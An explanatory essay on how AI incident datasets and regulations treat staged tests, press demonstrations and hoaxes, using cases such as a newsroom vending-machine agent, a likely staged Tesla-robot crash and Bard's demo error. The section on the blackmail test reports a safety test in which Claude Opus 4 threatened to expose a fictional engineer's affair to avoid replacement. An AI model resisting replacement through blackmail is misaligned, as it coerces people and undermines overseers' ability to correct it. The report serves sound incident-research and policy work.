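# Should staged experiments and press demonstrations count as AI incidents?

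## What AI incident datasets record and how staged events reach them

Artificial intelligence (AI) incident datasets are public collections of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Some of those events are experiments. In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal agreed to let an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself) run a vending machine in its newsroom. The agent lost money, and two datasets now list the loss as an AI incident. This raises the question of whether an event set up as a test should count as an incident.

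### What the datasets are for

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, is modeled on aviation, where investigators record crashes and close calls in a shared archive. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, credited that practice with much of the industry's growing safety, with deaths per passenger mile down 81-fold since 1970. McGregor argued that companies kept repeating one another's AI mistakes because they had no such archive, and proposed the database as a remedy.

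McGregor gave examples of how its readers might use it at work. A product manager planning a recommendation system for children would find the case in which YouTube Kids suggested unsuitable videos. A risk officer about to launch a translation feature would find the case of a man who was arrested after his "good morning" post was mistranslated as "attack them". An engineer working on a self-driving car would learn that a camera system in China had publicly identified a woman as a jaywalker after detecting her picture on the side of a bus. These readers need to know that a failure can happen. A single well-described case is enough to show them that, and a failure in a test may do so about as well as an accident does.

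Datasets can also reveal hazards that nobody had thought to look for. In *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Frase and Dixon note that testing before release often misses what happens under real conditions. As a comparison, they cite American banks, which had to report every cash transaction above $10,000. The resulting data was tidy, but criminals soon learned to stay out of it. The suspicious activity report, a later form with room for free text, was messier but much better at catching new kinds of crime. Frase and Dixon think reports by journalists, academics and other watchdogs, though similarly inconsistent, are likely to catch unexpected harms.

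Policymakers also use incident datasets. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* to give policymakers and others evidence about the risks of AI. By November 2026 the monitor held about 18,900 entries.

Estimating risk requires more of the data than any of this, because it depends on how many events there are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with the growth of AI use. This comparison needs a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated that people in the United States had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they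 sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. They estimated that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad conversations therefore grew by two thirds, while their share fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The figures are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's published data to all other chatbots, but the two trends clearly run in opposite directions. It is hard to say how a test should count in such a rate, because its failure occurred during use that would not otherwise have happened.

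### The basic terms

Both datasets define incidents in terms of harm. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, people's rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

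The AI Incident Database has a similar second category, the AI issue. Like a hazard, an issue is something that could lead to harm but that nobody has yet tied to a harmful event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because the review queue had filled with reports that showed a danger without a harmful event. Their example was a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified anyone, so they could not enter an incident, but discarding the reports also seemed wrong.

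The definitions differ on near harm, a chain of events that would readily have caused harm if something outside the AI system had not stopped it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, that is usually not near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites its entry on Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. A trial that a bystander halted just in time could therefore be an incident in one dataset and a hazard in the other because the two treat near harm differently, not because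 it was a trial.

The deployer is the person or organisation that put the AI system to use, as distinct from the developer who built it. In ordinary incidents, the deployer is often a company and the harmed party a customer or bystander. In staged events, the same party can be both deployer and harmed party. The AI Incident Database's record of the vending machine, *Incident 1313*, lists The Wall Street Journal and Andon Labs, the startup that set up the machine, in both roles.

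### From event to record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public dataset. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as a failure of AI, and a record of it must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the dataset must pick up the report, and the report must fit the dataset's definitions. Many real harms drop out early, for instance when a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes and no applicant ever finds out. Staged events pass the first four filters more easily because their organisers are watching for trouble and already know that AI is involved. When the organiser is a newspaper, it also writes the report.

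The next step differs between datasets. Contributors to the AI Incident Database send in links, mostly to news articles, and human editors decide what to do with them. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026, and found that most contributors pass on articles they have come across rather than searching for incidents. The editors keep the evidence separate from their own account of the event. A report is a source document, while an incident record is the editors' short, numbered summary of what happened. Several reports can support one record.

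The vending machine incident has only one report, the Journal's article, which became Report 6754 and which an editor attached to Incident 1313. The editor dated the incident 18 December 2025, the day the article came out, because the article does not give the exact day the losses began. The title and description mention the zero prices, the odd purchases and the missing money, but not that it was all an experiment. The standard fields (developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems involved) have no obvious place for that fact, though an editor could add it in a note.

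The OECD uses software to classify events. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event. Language models then label each group an incident, a hazard or unrelated, write its title and summary, and merge entries that seem to describe the same event. The vending machine entry is titled *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). The title shows that the event was staged, but this played no visible part in the classification. According to the machine-written explanation, the event is an incident because the agent's pricing and sales decisions lost money.

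Incident datasets include other staged events besides the vending machine. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for 2025 entries on chatbots and self-harm, they found twelve that fully matched their question. Six concerned individuals who had died, hurt themselves or thought of doing so. Three were reports of safety tests in which testers had got chatbots to give harmful answers. The other three were composites, such as a professional body's general warning. Tests made up a quarter of this sample, but twelve entries are too few to show how common tests are across the database.

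Other researchers build on the entries in these datasets. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 news articles from the two datasets and a third, and treats them as a single body of evidence even though the three define harm and incident differently. An editor's or language model's decision about one newspaper's experiment can therefore affect later research, whose readers may not see the article that explains the experiment.

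### Kinds of staged event

A staged event is one that somebody arranged to test, watch or show an AI system. Some are simulations, in which the people, money and systems at stake are invented. For example, a laboratory might give an agent an imaginary shop, with imaginary customers and play money, and see whether it goes bankrupt. Others are live trials, which involve real money, people or systems. The newsroom vending machine was a live trial. Stress testers at Anthropic, which developed the underlying Claude model, designed it to see what an agent would do with autonomy, money and human colleagues, according to the Journal's article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

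Journalists and campaigners also test companies' products without permission, and the companies may not know about the tests. For example, a reporter might open an account posing as a fourteen-year-old and ask a chatbot about dieting. This falls somewhere between a simulation and a live trial, because the child is fictional but the product is the one the public uses and its answers are real.

A demonstration is a run that the system's promoter arranges for an audience, and it differs from a test in that the promoter badly wants it to go well. A fabricated event is one whose reported facts are false, usually because somebody invented them for publicity. It may not be an event, but it belongs in the list because a published report of it can look exactly like a report of a live trial. Neither dataset has much protection against fabricated events when reports are added. The OECD does not independently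 verify the news articles it draws on, and Atherton and McGregor describe the AI Incident Database as a record of public allegations, whose editors do not rule on every factual claim.

All of these contrast with an unplanned event, a failure or misuse in ordinary use that nobody arranged as a test or a show.

The word "staged" blurs three questions that have separate answers. Did somebody intend the run? Did somebody intend the failure? Was the harm real?

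| Kind of event | Run intended as a test or show? | Failure intended? | Harm real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes | Often, if the aim is to find weaknesses | No, the stakes are invented |
| Live trial | Yes | Sometimes | It can be |
| Test of someone else's product | Yes, by the tester | Often | Rarely for the tester, possibly for others |
| Demonstration | Yes | No | It can be, for the promoter or for others |
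| Fabricated event | There was no such run, or not as described | Does not apply | Not the harm in the story, though the story may do some |
| Unplanned event | No | Only in cases of misuse | Yes, if it is an incident and not a near harm |

The vending machine run was intended and the money was real, but whether the failure was intended is harder to answer. The agent had instructions to make a profit, and the journalists spent hours persuading it not to. Incident 1313 has the machine-assigned intent label "Unintentional", from a risk classification developed at MIT. The label fairly describes an agent that missed its goal. It fits the journalists less well, since they were trying to make the agent fail, and a single field for intent cannot record both intentions.

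Intention also can't settle whether an event belongs in a dataset. Both datasets accept misuse in which the harm is deliberate, such as when a fraudster clones a voice to rob a pensioner. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include documented harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". If a deliberate crime can be an incident, then somebody's intention to run a trial, or even to make it fail, is a weak reason for leaving it out. Any good reason has to rest on something else, such as whether the harm was real, who bore it, or what the data are for.

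The people who assembled the AI Incident Database's first entries chose them mainly by whether they had caused harm. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant, Sam Yoon, turned links gathered by two earlier collectors into Google searches and read the promising results on the first three pages. Yoon left out results that were "hypothetical, academic and/or did not cause real harm". That rule clearly excludes simulations but seems to admit a live trial that loses real money, unless "academic" covers all experiments, including a newspaper's. The rule applied only to the initial collection. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that editors accept or reject later submissions under a set of rules that grows as new cases come in.

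## Finding out what was staged and what was real

An editor has to establish what happened before judging whether a harm was real or who bore it. This is difficult when a company arranges a demonstration for publicity, because the journalists who cover it often have little to go on except the company's own video and press release. In 2019 a robot maker announced a crash that it had almost certainly staged. In 2023 Google advertised a chatbot with a clip that contained a genuine mistake, and much of the press blamed the mistake for a loss of about $100 billion that had other possible causes.

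### The Tesla that "killed" a robot

On 6 January 2019, just before the Consumer Electronics Show (CES), a technology trade fair in Las Vegas, the Russian company Promobot announced that a self-driving Tesla Model S had hit and destroyed one of its humanoid robots. Dezeen's *Robot run over by self-driving Tesla on way to CES* repeated the company's account. According to the company, a line of identical robots was heading for the exhibition hall with its engineers when one "missed its way" and rolled onto the road of a car park. George Caldera said he had switched the Tesla into a self-driving mode and was only a passenger. Promobot posted a video and complained on Twitter to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, that his car had killed "a guiltless robot".

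The Daily Mail ran the story with quotes from Caldera. The news agency UPI picked it up on 10 January. UPI's first sentence attributed the claim to Promobot, but its report then stated as fact that the video showed a self-driving Tesla colliding with the robot. By then, sceptics had been disputing the story for at least two days. InsideEVs, an electric car site, explained in *Is The Tesla Model S Really A Robot Killer?* that it had held the story back because it "didn't really add up".

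Promobot claimed that the car was driving itself, that it struck the robot, and that the robot had wandered off on its own. The evidence against the self-driving claim is the strongest. Tesla sold no self-driving mode in January 2019. It did sell Autopilot, a driver assistance system for highways and other well-marked roads, but this was unlikely to work on a car park road, according to Electrek's *A robot company stages Tesla crash as a PR stunt*. Voice of America's *Did a Self-Driving Tesla Really Destroy a Russian Robot?*, a fact check by the US government's broadcaster, added that the car's right turn signal comes on about twelve seconds into the video, and that only a driver could have switched it on. If a person was driving, the Tesla was not acting as an AI system, whether or not it touched the robot.

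The Tesla may not have touched the robot. In the video, the car passes very close and the robot then topples over. In *Tesla in autopilot whacks a robot at CES (or does it?)*, brad (2019), who blogs about self-driving cars, could not tell whether the two made contact and thought the fall was not consistent with a hit. InsideEVs found it odd that the robot had stayed upright when it came off a high kerb.

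The video doesn't show how the robot got into the road, although Electrek thought the camera angle would have captured it. brad visited the site, the entrance driveway of the Westgate hotel, and concluded that nobody could have been moving robots into the hall that way. The "police" who came to the scene arrived in a security company's car.

Some other clues are weaker. Caldera's quotes included the sentence "I thought the flivver would come round", which Voice of America considered highly unusual for a native speaker of English. But a clumsy translation could have produced it, and the Daily Mail did not reply when the fact checkers asked how it had obtained the quotes.

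Promobot never said the crash was staged, and it wrote to brad to insist that it was real. The employee who runs to the robot in the video told brad at the show that he was afraid of having to answer for a $30,000 machine. brad pointed out that an employee would also say this if the crash were a hoax, and put the chance of a hoax at 99%. Voice of America rated the claim false. These verdicts rest on several kinds of circumstantial evidence, most of which anyone can check by watching the video or standing in the driveway. Being able to check the evidence helps because not all of the critics were neutral. Electrek's article, for example, also complained about the amount of bad press Tesla was getting.

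The company had attracted suspicion before. In June 2016 it reported that a robot had left its laboratory in Perm, Russia, through a gate that an engineer forgot to shut, travelled about 50 metres to a street and blocked traffic when its battery ran out. Manufacturing Business Technology noticed that the robot's screen was lit in all the pictures, although the battery was supposedly dead. Business Insider questioned how staff could have taken 40 minutes to notice that the robot was gone, and why the company's post about the disruption advertised two chances to see it. About a week later, according to Live Science's *Artificially Intelligent Russian Robot Makes a Run for It … Again*, the same robot reportedly tried to escape a second time. Even so, BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt* conceded that there was no conclusive proof. The 2016 episode is a good reason to examine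 the 2019 one closely, but it is weak evidence that the later one was staged, since nobody proved that the escape was a stunt either.

Non-exhaustive searches of the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, a third public collection of AI incidents, found no record of the Tesla story. The AI Incident Database opened to the public almost two years after the story, and perhaps nobody ever submitted it, so the lack of a record does not show that an editor recognized the story as staged.

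A classifier that relied on press reports could easily have accepted the collision in the UPI article as an incident. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) covers robots that ran into barriers, thrashed about or broke at the waist during preparations for a robot competition and a trade conference. In its machine-written explanation, damage to a robot counts as harm to property. The same reasoning would apply to the UPI article, which described an AI system, a collision and a wrecked robot.

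### Bard and the $100 billion

Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023 and posted a short animated clip of it on Twitter. In the clip, a user asks what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell their nine-year-old about. The Verge's *Google's AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023) quoted one of Bard's three bullet points, which credited the telescope with the first pictures of any planet beyond our solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, 17 years before the James Webb telescope launched.

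Nobody disputes this error. Astronomers corrected it on Twitter, NASA's website gives the correct date, and Google itself had published the evidence. Google had no reason to add a mistake to its own advertisement, though it could have edited the clip. Its spokesperson responded that the episode showed the importance of rigorous testing.

The AI Incident Database's *Google's Bard Shared Factually Inaccurate Info in Promo Video* (Incident 467) lists Google as both developer and deployer, and only Google and its shareholders as harmed parties. According to the description, the false answer was "reportedly causing shares to temporarily plummet", so the harm in this record depends on the share price. Without the drop, an editor would have to decide whether a false sentence in an advertisement meets the harm threshold by itself under the written definitions.

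Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, really did fall. They dropped by as much as 9% during trading on Wednesday 8 February, according to Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023). Advisor Perspectives (2023) put the day's loss at 7.7%, or more than $100 billion in market value. The figures vary with the time of day and the starting point. Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, put the company's value at $1.27 trillion on Wednesday and $1.35 trillion the week before, a difference of only $80 billion.

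It is much less certain that the error caused the fall, because other bad news for Google arrived at almost the same time:

| Date in February 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 | Google announces Bard and posts the clip |
| Tuesday 7 | Microsoft announces a public version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT functions; an astronomer corrects Bard's answer on Twitter |
| Wednesday 8 | Reuters reports the error; Google then holds a live-streamed event in Paris without explaining how or when Bard will become part of its search engine; Alphabet's shares fall by 7.7% and Microsoft's rise by about 3% |
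| Thursday 9 | Alphabet's shares fall by about another 4% |

In its opening sentence, Reuters named both the error and a company event that "failed to dazzle" as causes. CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023) did not mention the error. It reported that the shares slid during the Paris event and suggested that investors had hoped for more, given the competition from Microsoft. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore told clients that the event contained "little incremental news".

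The two explanations also overlap. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google had been scrambling to catch up in search and made the embarrassing mistake because it rushed its announcement. If investors agreed, the error mattered because it seemed to confirm that Google was behind. The rise in Microsoft's shares is consistent with competition as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the error, since anything that damaged confidence in Google would have helped its rival. Advisor Perspectives compared the fall with the 2.8% drop after Alphabet's disappointing earnings a few days earlier, and took the difference as a measure of how much investors now cared about AI.

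Separating the causes of Alphabet's fall would take minute-by-minute share prices, the exact times of the Reuters story and the presentation, and an estimate of how the shares would have moved anyway. Microsoft could serve as a comparison, because its Bing demonstration contained errors too. A week later Fortune (2023) reported that Bing's users were compiling a repository of "failure cases". If Microsoft's shares barely moved when its errors came out, a wrong answer in a demonstration would seem a poor explanation for a fall as large as Alphabet's. For now the most defensible position is the one in KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?*, that the error "likely played a role", though nobody has shown how large that role was.

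Incident 467 has fourteen reports attached. Nine of the headlines link the fall in shares to the error, two mention the fall but not the error, and three don't mention the shares. The nine reports that make the link all describe the same afternoon, and most were written within hours, so they are not nine separate findings about why investors sold.

Later research omits the editor's "reportedly." *When AI Fails, What's Next?* cites the database for a loss of about $100 billion and lists it under legal and financial consequences. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls the consequences of the error "immediate and severe" and mentions neither the Paris event nor Microsoft. It also says scientists identified the error within minutes of the clip's release, but the astronomer's tweet reproduced in The Guardian's *Google AI chatbot Bard sends shares plummeting after it gives wrong answer*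 (2023) is dated the next day. The database's word "temporarily" is also questionable, because the shares did not recover the next day and KSL put the two-day loss at $160 billion.

### Robots that fall on stage

People rarely doubt that a failure happened when a robot falls over in front of an audience. In early 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company XPeng fell on stage in Shenzhen, and the OECD's monitor recorded the fall. The entry, *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), also covers a different robot that hit and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu.

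Combining the two events makes the entry hard to use. The machine-written explanation starts with the spectator's injury, so it is unclear whether the fall in Shenzhen would have counted as an incident on its own. A researcher who counts entries will find one incident, although two robots failed in two cities and only one failure is known to have hurt anybody. An editor who keeps the events separate can ask who was controlling each robot and what damage it did.

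### Five checks, in order

The first question is who arranged the run, and answering it usually means tracing the articles back to whoever first published the video or announcement. Dezeen, UPI and the Daily Mail all based their reports of the Tesla crash on Promobot's claim and some quotes nobody could trace, so they were not three independent sources. Atherton and McGregor advise editors of the AI Incident Database to avoid "derivative rewrites that add no reporting and obscure the original source". Knowing who arranged the run also helps to show what kind of event it was. The newsroom vending machine is an easy case because the Journal explained in its own article who had set it up.

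The next question is who gains from the story. Jalopnik's *Of Course That Stupid Tesla-On-Autopilot Hitting A Robot Video* pointed out that Promobot rents out robots for promotional use, and the company was about to exhibit at a trade fair, so it had an obvious motive. Google gained nothing from a story about its chatbot's mistake, so its acceptance of the error is good evidence that it happened. A motive does not prove a hoax, because companies also make use of genuine accidents. Live Science observed that Promobot was capitalising on the 2016 escape whether or not anyone had planned it.

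The third check is whether logs or raw footage exist. For a shopping agent, these would be the full conversation and the payment records, and for a robot or a car, the control data and an uncut video that starts well before the failure. Promobot released a neatly framed video without sound, which did not show how the robot had reached the roadside. Data from the Tesla could have shown which driving mode was on. If an organiser releases only extracts, an editor should ask what the rest contains, because extracts can make a test with one alarming answer and a hundred dull ones look alarming throughout.

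After that, an editor should look for confirmation from someone with no interest in the story. In Las Vegas this could have been the hotel, the police or the organisers of the fair, but none of the coverage cited any of them to confirm the crash. Confirming one part of a story does not confirm the rest. For Bard, astronomers and NASA's website were enough to confirm the error, but they provided no evidence about the share price.

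Under the guide for the AI Incident Database, editors should consider whether a source is the developer, the deployer, the harmed party, a regulator, an opponent or a journalist. Atherton and McGregor note that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did but still be written to protect it from blame, while journalists may be independent but have only partial access. They think the strongest records often combine both kinds of source.

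The guide's advice on choosing the main source for a record needs care with publicity stunts. It ranks primary documents highest, including court filings, recall reports and company disclosures. That works well when a company admits something it would rather hide, but Promobot's press release was also a primary document, and it served the company's interests. The guide does require that the document "directly establishes the event", and an editor who applies this requirement carefully would not accept a company's press release as proof of a crash that publicized its product.

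The last check is whether a human was secretly operating the system. This matters even when everything else in the story is true. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus humanoid robot handing out water knocked some bottles off a desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that some viewers thought the robot was copying an operator taking off a virtual reality headset.

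They had some reason to, because people had remotely controlled some of the Optimus robots at a Tesla event the year before, and the company had not advertised the remote control. Workers in headsets and motion-capture suits had also helped to train the robots. But Musk had said that AI alone controlled the robots in other appearances, and Tesla did not immediately respond to questions about the fall, so the matter remains open. If an operator did take off a headset, the robot copied a human movement, and the fall is little evidence of how well its AI works. In that case, the name of the event, "Autonomy Visualized", would be misleading.

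An editor can record this kind of uncertainty without resolving it. In June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts moves at an amusement park in Xinjiang, western China, kicked a boy, who was not seriously hurt. The cause is unknown. The AI Incident Database's record of the event lists both motion control systems and teleoperation systems among the technology involved, so a researcher can see that a person may have been controlling the robot.

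### When doubt remains

Many stories will fail at least one check, and the right response depends on which part is in doubt. If the event itself is in doubt, as with the Tesla crash, editors should keep the report out of the incident collection until an independent source confirms that the event happened. Atherton and McGregor require at least one source that supports the essential event, and want editors to be able to express any uncertainty "without turning the record into speculation". A record stating that a self-driving car reportedly hit a robot would meet neither requirement, because the car had no self-driving mode and may not have hit the robot.

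If the event is real but the role of AI is unclear, a record can include that doubt. The guide offers a standard note that editors can use to attribute the claim of AI involvement to a named source. If the harm is in doubt, the record needs careful wording. For Bard, the record would state the error as fact, give the fall in the shares separately, and add that news reports disagreed about the cause of the fall. The database uses the word "reportedly", which signals some doubt but leaves out the competing explanation.

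Independent confirmation should not be required in every case, because waiting for it could exclude genuine victims. A person whom a chatbot has harmed in private may have no witness, and the AI Incident Database exists to record allegations as well as proven facts. Requiring confirmation makes most sense when the party making the claim arranged the event and also profits from the attention. Such a party can usually provide logs, full footage or the names of witnesses, so its failure to do so is a stronger reason for doubt than an ordinary user's would be.

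When later reporting undermines a core premise of a published record, Atherton and McGregor tell editors in their guide to stop adding reports or to revise the record to reflect the uncertainty. Editors should not keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it. If the evidence no longer supports any AI involvement, they may have to move the record to another category or remove it from the incident collection. Atherton and McGregor also ask editors to correct errors openly and to add a note explaining any change to what the record covers.

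Keeping a note of rejected stories would also help. The original articles about a hoax often stay online without a correction, and another contributor may submit one of them years later. If the note briefly explains why editors rejected the story, the next editor can handle the submission quickly instead of investigating the story again.

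## What the written definitions say about tests and demonstrations

The AI Incident Database and the OECD wrote their definitions to decide what belongs in a public collection. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York wrote theirs to decide when a company must report an event to a regulator, and they generally require much more serious harm. Once an editor has established what happened, they can check whether each definition requires real harm, and whether it matters what anyone intended, whether the affected people consented, and where the event took place, such as in a laboratory rather than a shop.

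A test from 2025 is a good example to try on all of them, because it alarmed many people and harmed nobody.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 4 with a safety report on its behavior in testing. HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) described one series of tests, in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and could read some emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

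Anthropic's safety report gave a blackmail rate of 84% for runs in which the emails said that the new system shared the model's values. According to Anthropic, the model strongly preferred ethical ways of preserving itself, but the testers deliberately designed these scenarios so that its "only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". The 84% therefore does not estimate how often the model would blackmail somebody in an ordinary office.

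This was a simulation in which the company, the engineer and the affair were all invented. The AI Incident Database stores HuffPost's article as Report 5267. A report can support either an incident or an issue, and this one's page does not show which the editors chose, although their guide points fairly clearly to one of them.

### The AI Incident Database

Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to ask about a possible incident:

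1. Is there a specific event, and not just a general risk or trend?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harmful event?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

The blackmail test meets most of these criteria. It was a traceable series of runs, the system has a name, and the evidence comes from the developer's own report. It fails on harm. The editor has to identify an affected person, institution or interest and a consequence worse than ordinary inconvenience, but the only victim was a fictional character in the test's emails. The question about cause is also hard to apply, because editors are supposed to ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and there was no harm.

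Near harm is harder to rule out, but no chain of events led from the model to a living person, so there was nothing for an outside factor to stop. Somebody could argue that the fiction was the outside factor, since a real engineer would have received a real threat, but that describes a different event. The guide's advice on hacking also supports ruling out near harm. Under that advice, an attempted attack can be near harm only if "a real target" was in danger, and editors should not treat every blocked attempt or demonstration as a close call.

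A small change to the test could alter the answer. If the model had emailed a real employee from a working account, and the threat failed to arrive only because the employee's mailbox was full, that would probably be near harm. If the testers had installed a filter that blocked the threat, it probably would not be near harm, because the guide excludes cases where a built-in safeguard works. An editor would have to decide whether the filter was part of the system, but the guide defines an AI system broadly enough to include the workflow around a model.

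Atherton and McGregor also list several kinds of material that editors should normally leave out of the incident collection. Two of them concern tests directly:

- a model's mistakes, poor benchmark scores or made-up answers, if they never leave a test or a private draft and nothing important depends on them
- demonstrations of a security weakness, in which a researcher shows that an attack works, if nobody uses the attack to cause harm and no outsider comes close to harm

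Both exclusions depend on consequences as well as setting. An error is excluded only if it stays inside testing and has no consequential use, so a trial that spends real money is not clearly excluded. This may be why the newsroom vending machine could be accepted as an incident without breaking the rules. The exclusions are also presumptions, so an editor can still accept a source in an excluded category if it documents a concrete event that meets the criteria for cause and harm.

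The guide takes the same approach to other kinds of AI failure. If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer notices it in a private draft, that is normally a product error or an issue, but if the lawyer files the document with a court, it is an incident. A deceptive image made for a laboratory demonstration is usually an issue, while a deceptive video circulated to defraud investors is an incident. The AI may have done the same thing in both cases of each pair, but the classification depends on whether its output reached anyone it could hurt. A laboratory setting matters mainly because outputs there usually don't reach such people.

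Tests of public chatbots, such as a reporter posing as a fourteen-year-old to ask about dieting, are harder to classify. Under the guide, a harmful answer alone does not make a test an incident, and editors should look for signs such as reliance on the answer, psychological injury, disclosure of private information or an unauthorized action. The reporter does not intend to follow the advice, so the test is best treated as an issue. If the article also describes a real child who followed similar advice, that child's case could be an incident, with the test as supporting evidence about the product.

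The threshold for harm is otherwise low. A corrected court filing or brief damage to someone's reputation may be enough, but an editor should not accept a software defect unless it had a documented bad consequence that matters beyond the malfunction itself. A humanoid robot that falls during a demonstration and gets up again has only malfunctioned. If the fall breaks the robot, the guide counts the property damage as harm, regardless of who owns the robot.

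The guide usually classifies an incorrect answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error, unless a concrete harmful consequence follows. Bard's false sentence about the James Webb telescope would therefore probably not have been an incident without the fall in Alphabet's shares. An editor could still point to the damage to Google's reputation, but would need evidence of more than a day of mockery.

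The guide has no rule for cases where the harmed party agreed to the trial or where somebody staged the whole event. The closest it comes is its definition of a deployer, who used the system in "the real-world setting", a phrase that fits a live trial but not a simulation. Two editors could therefore disagree about whether a consenting company's loss counts as harm, and both could reasonably claim to be following the guide.

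These gaps make little difference for the blackmail test. The test neither caused nor nearly caused harm, but it showed a danger that could appear in real use. That fits the database's definition of an issue, so an editor would need an unusual reason to file Report 5267 as an incident.

### The OECD

The OECD's definition of an incident covers a wide range of events but requires actual harm. It lists four types: harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

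The definition covers the development of an AI system as well as its use, and testing is part of development, so a test can be an incident. The definition makes no exception for intentional harm, consenting participants or laboratory events. It also sets no minimum amount of damage and does not require the damaged property to belong to someone other than the deployer. A company breaking its own robot on stage can therefore count as an incident, even if few readers would consider it a problem for policymakers.

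The blackmail test is not an incident under this definition, because it led to none of the four harms. A hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms, so whether the test counts as one depends on how it is described. The test runs could not plausibly have harmed anyone, since the engineer did not exist. But Anthropic was about to release a model that had attempted blackmail in the test, and that circumstance could plausibly lead to harm once the model had access to real emails.

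The second description seems closer to the purpose of the category, which is to record potential harm before it happens. But because the definition does not specify how likely the harm must be, almost any published test with an alarming result could qualify. A robot that nearly crushes a worker would then have the same label as a model that threatens an imaginary engineer, although only the robot put anyone in immediate danger. The AI Incident Database separates these cases by treating the robot as an incident and the threat as an issue.

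In practice, language models classify events in the OECD's monitor, and the way journalists write about a test can affect the result. A model first classifies an event from a short summary. Language models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. In the OECD's own example, an event that starts as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles look like hazards. This vote gives some protection against one misleading article, but not if the whole press makes the same mistake. HuffPost's headline, for instance, describes the model as blackmailing engineers and does not mention a test, although the article's first sentence does. A classifier given the whole article should detect that the company was fictional, but a summary written from several headlines might omit this.

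Perset and Aranda intended their definitions to make different countries' rules compatible while leaving each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to address. Lawmakers have used that freedom mostly to narrow the scope.

### The European Union

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results. They resemble the OECD's harms, but three of them have a higher threshold:

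- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A danger that has not led to one of these harms is not a serious incident, however alarming, so the blackmail test does not qualify. The definition does not mention intention or consent.

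Other parts of the Act make the setting relevant. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a system or model goes on the market or into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The distinction is close to that between a simulation and a live trial.

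Article 60, as adopted in 2024, sets conditions for tests of this kind on certain high-risk AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. The organiser needs a testing plan approved by the national authority and, with a narrow exception for law enforcement, the informed consent of participants. If a serious incident happens during the test, the organiser must report it under the same article as any other serious incident. The organiser must also reduce the danger immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the test.

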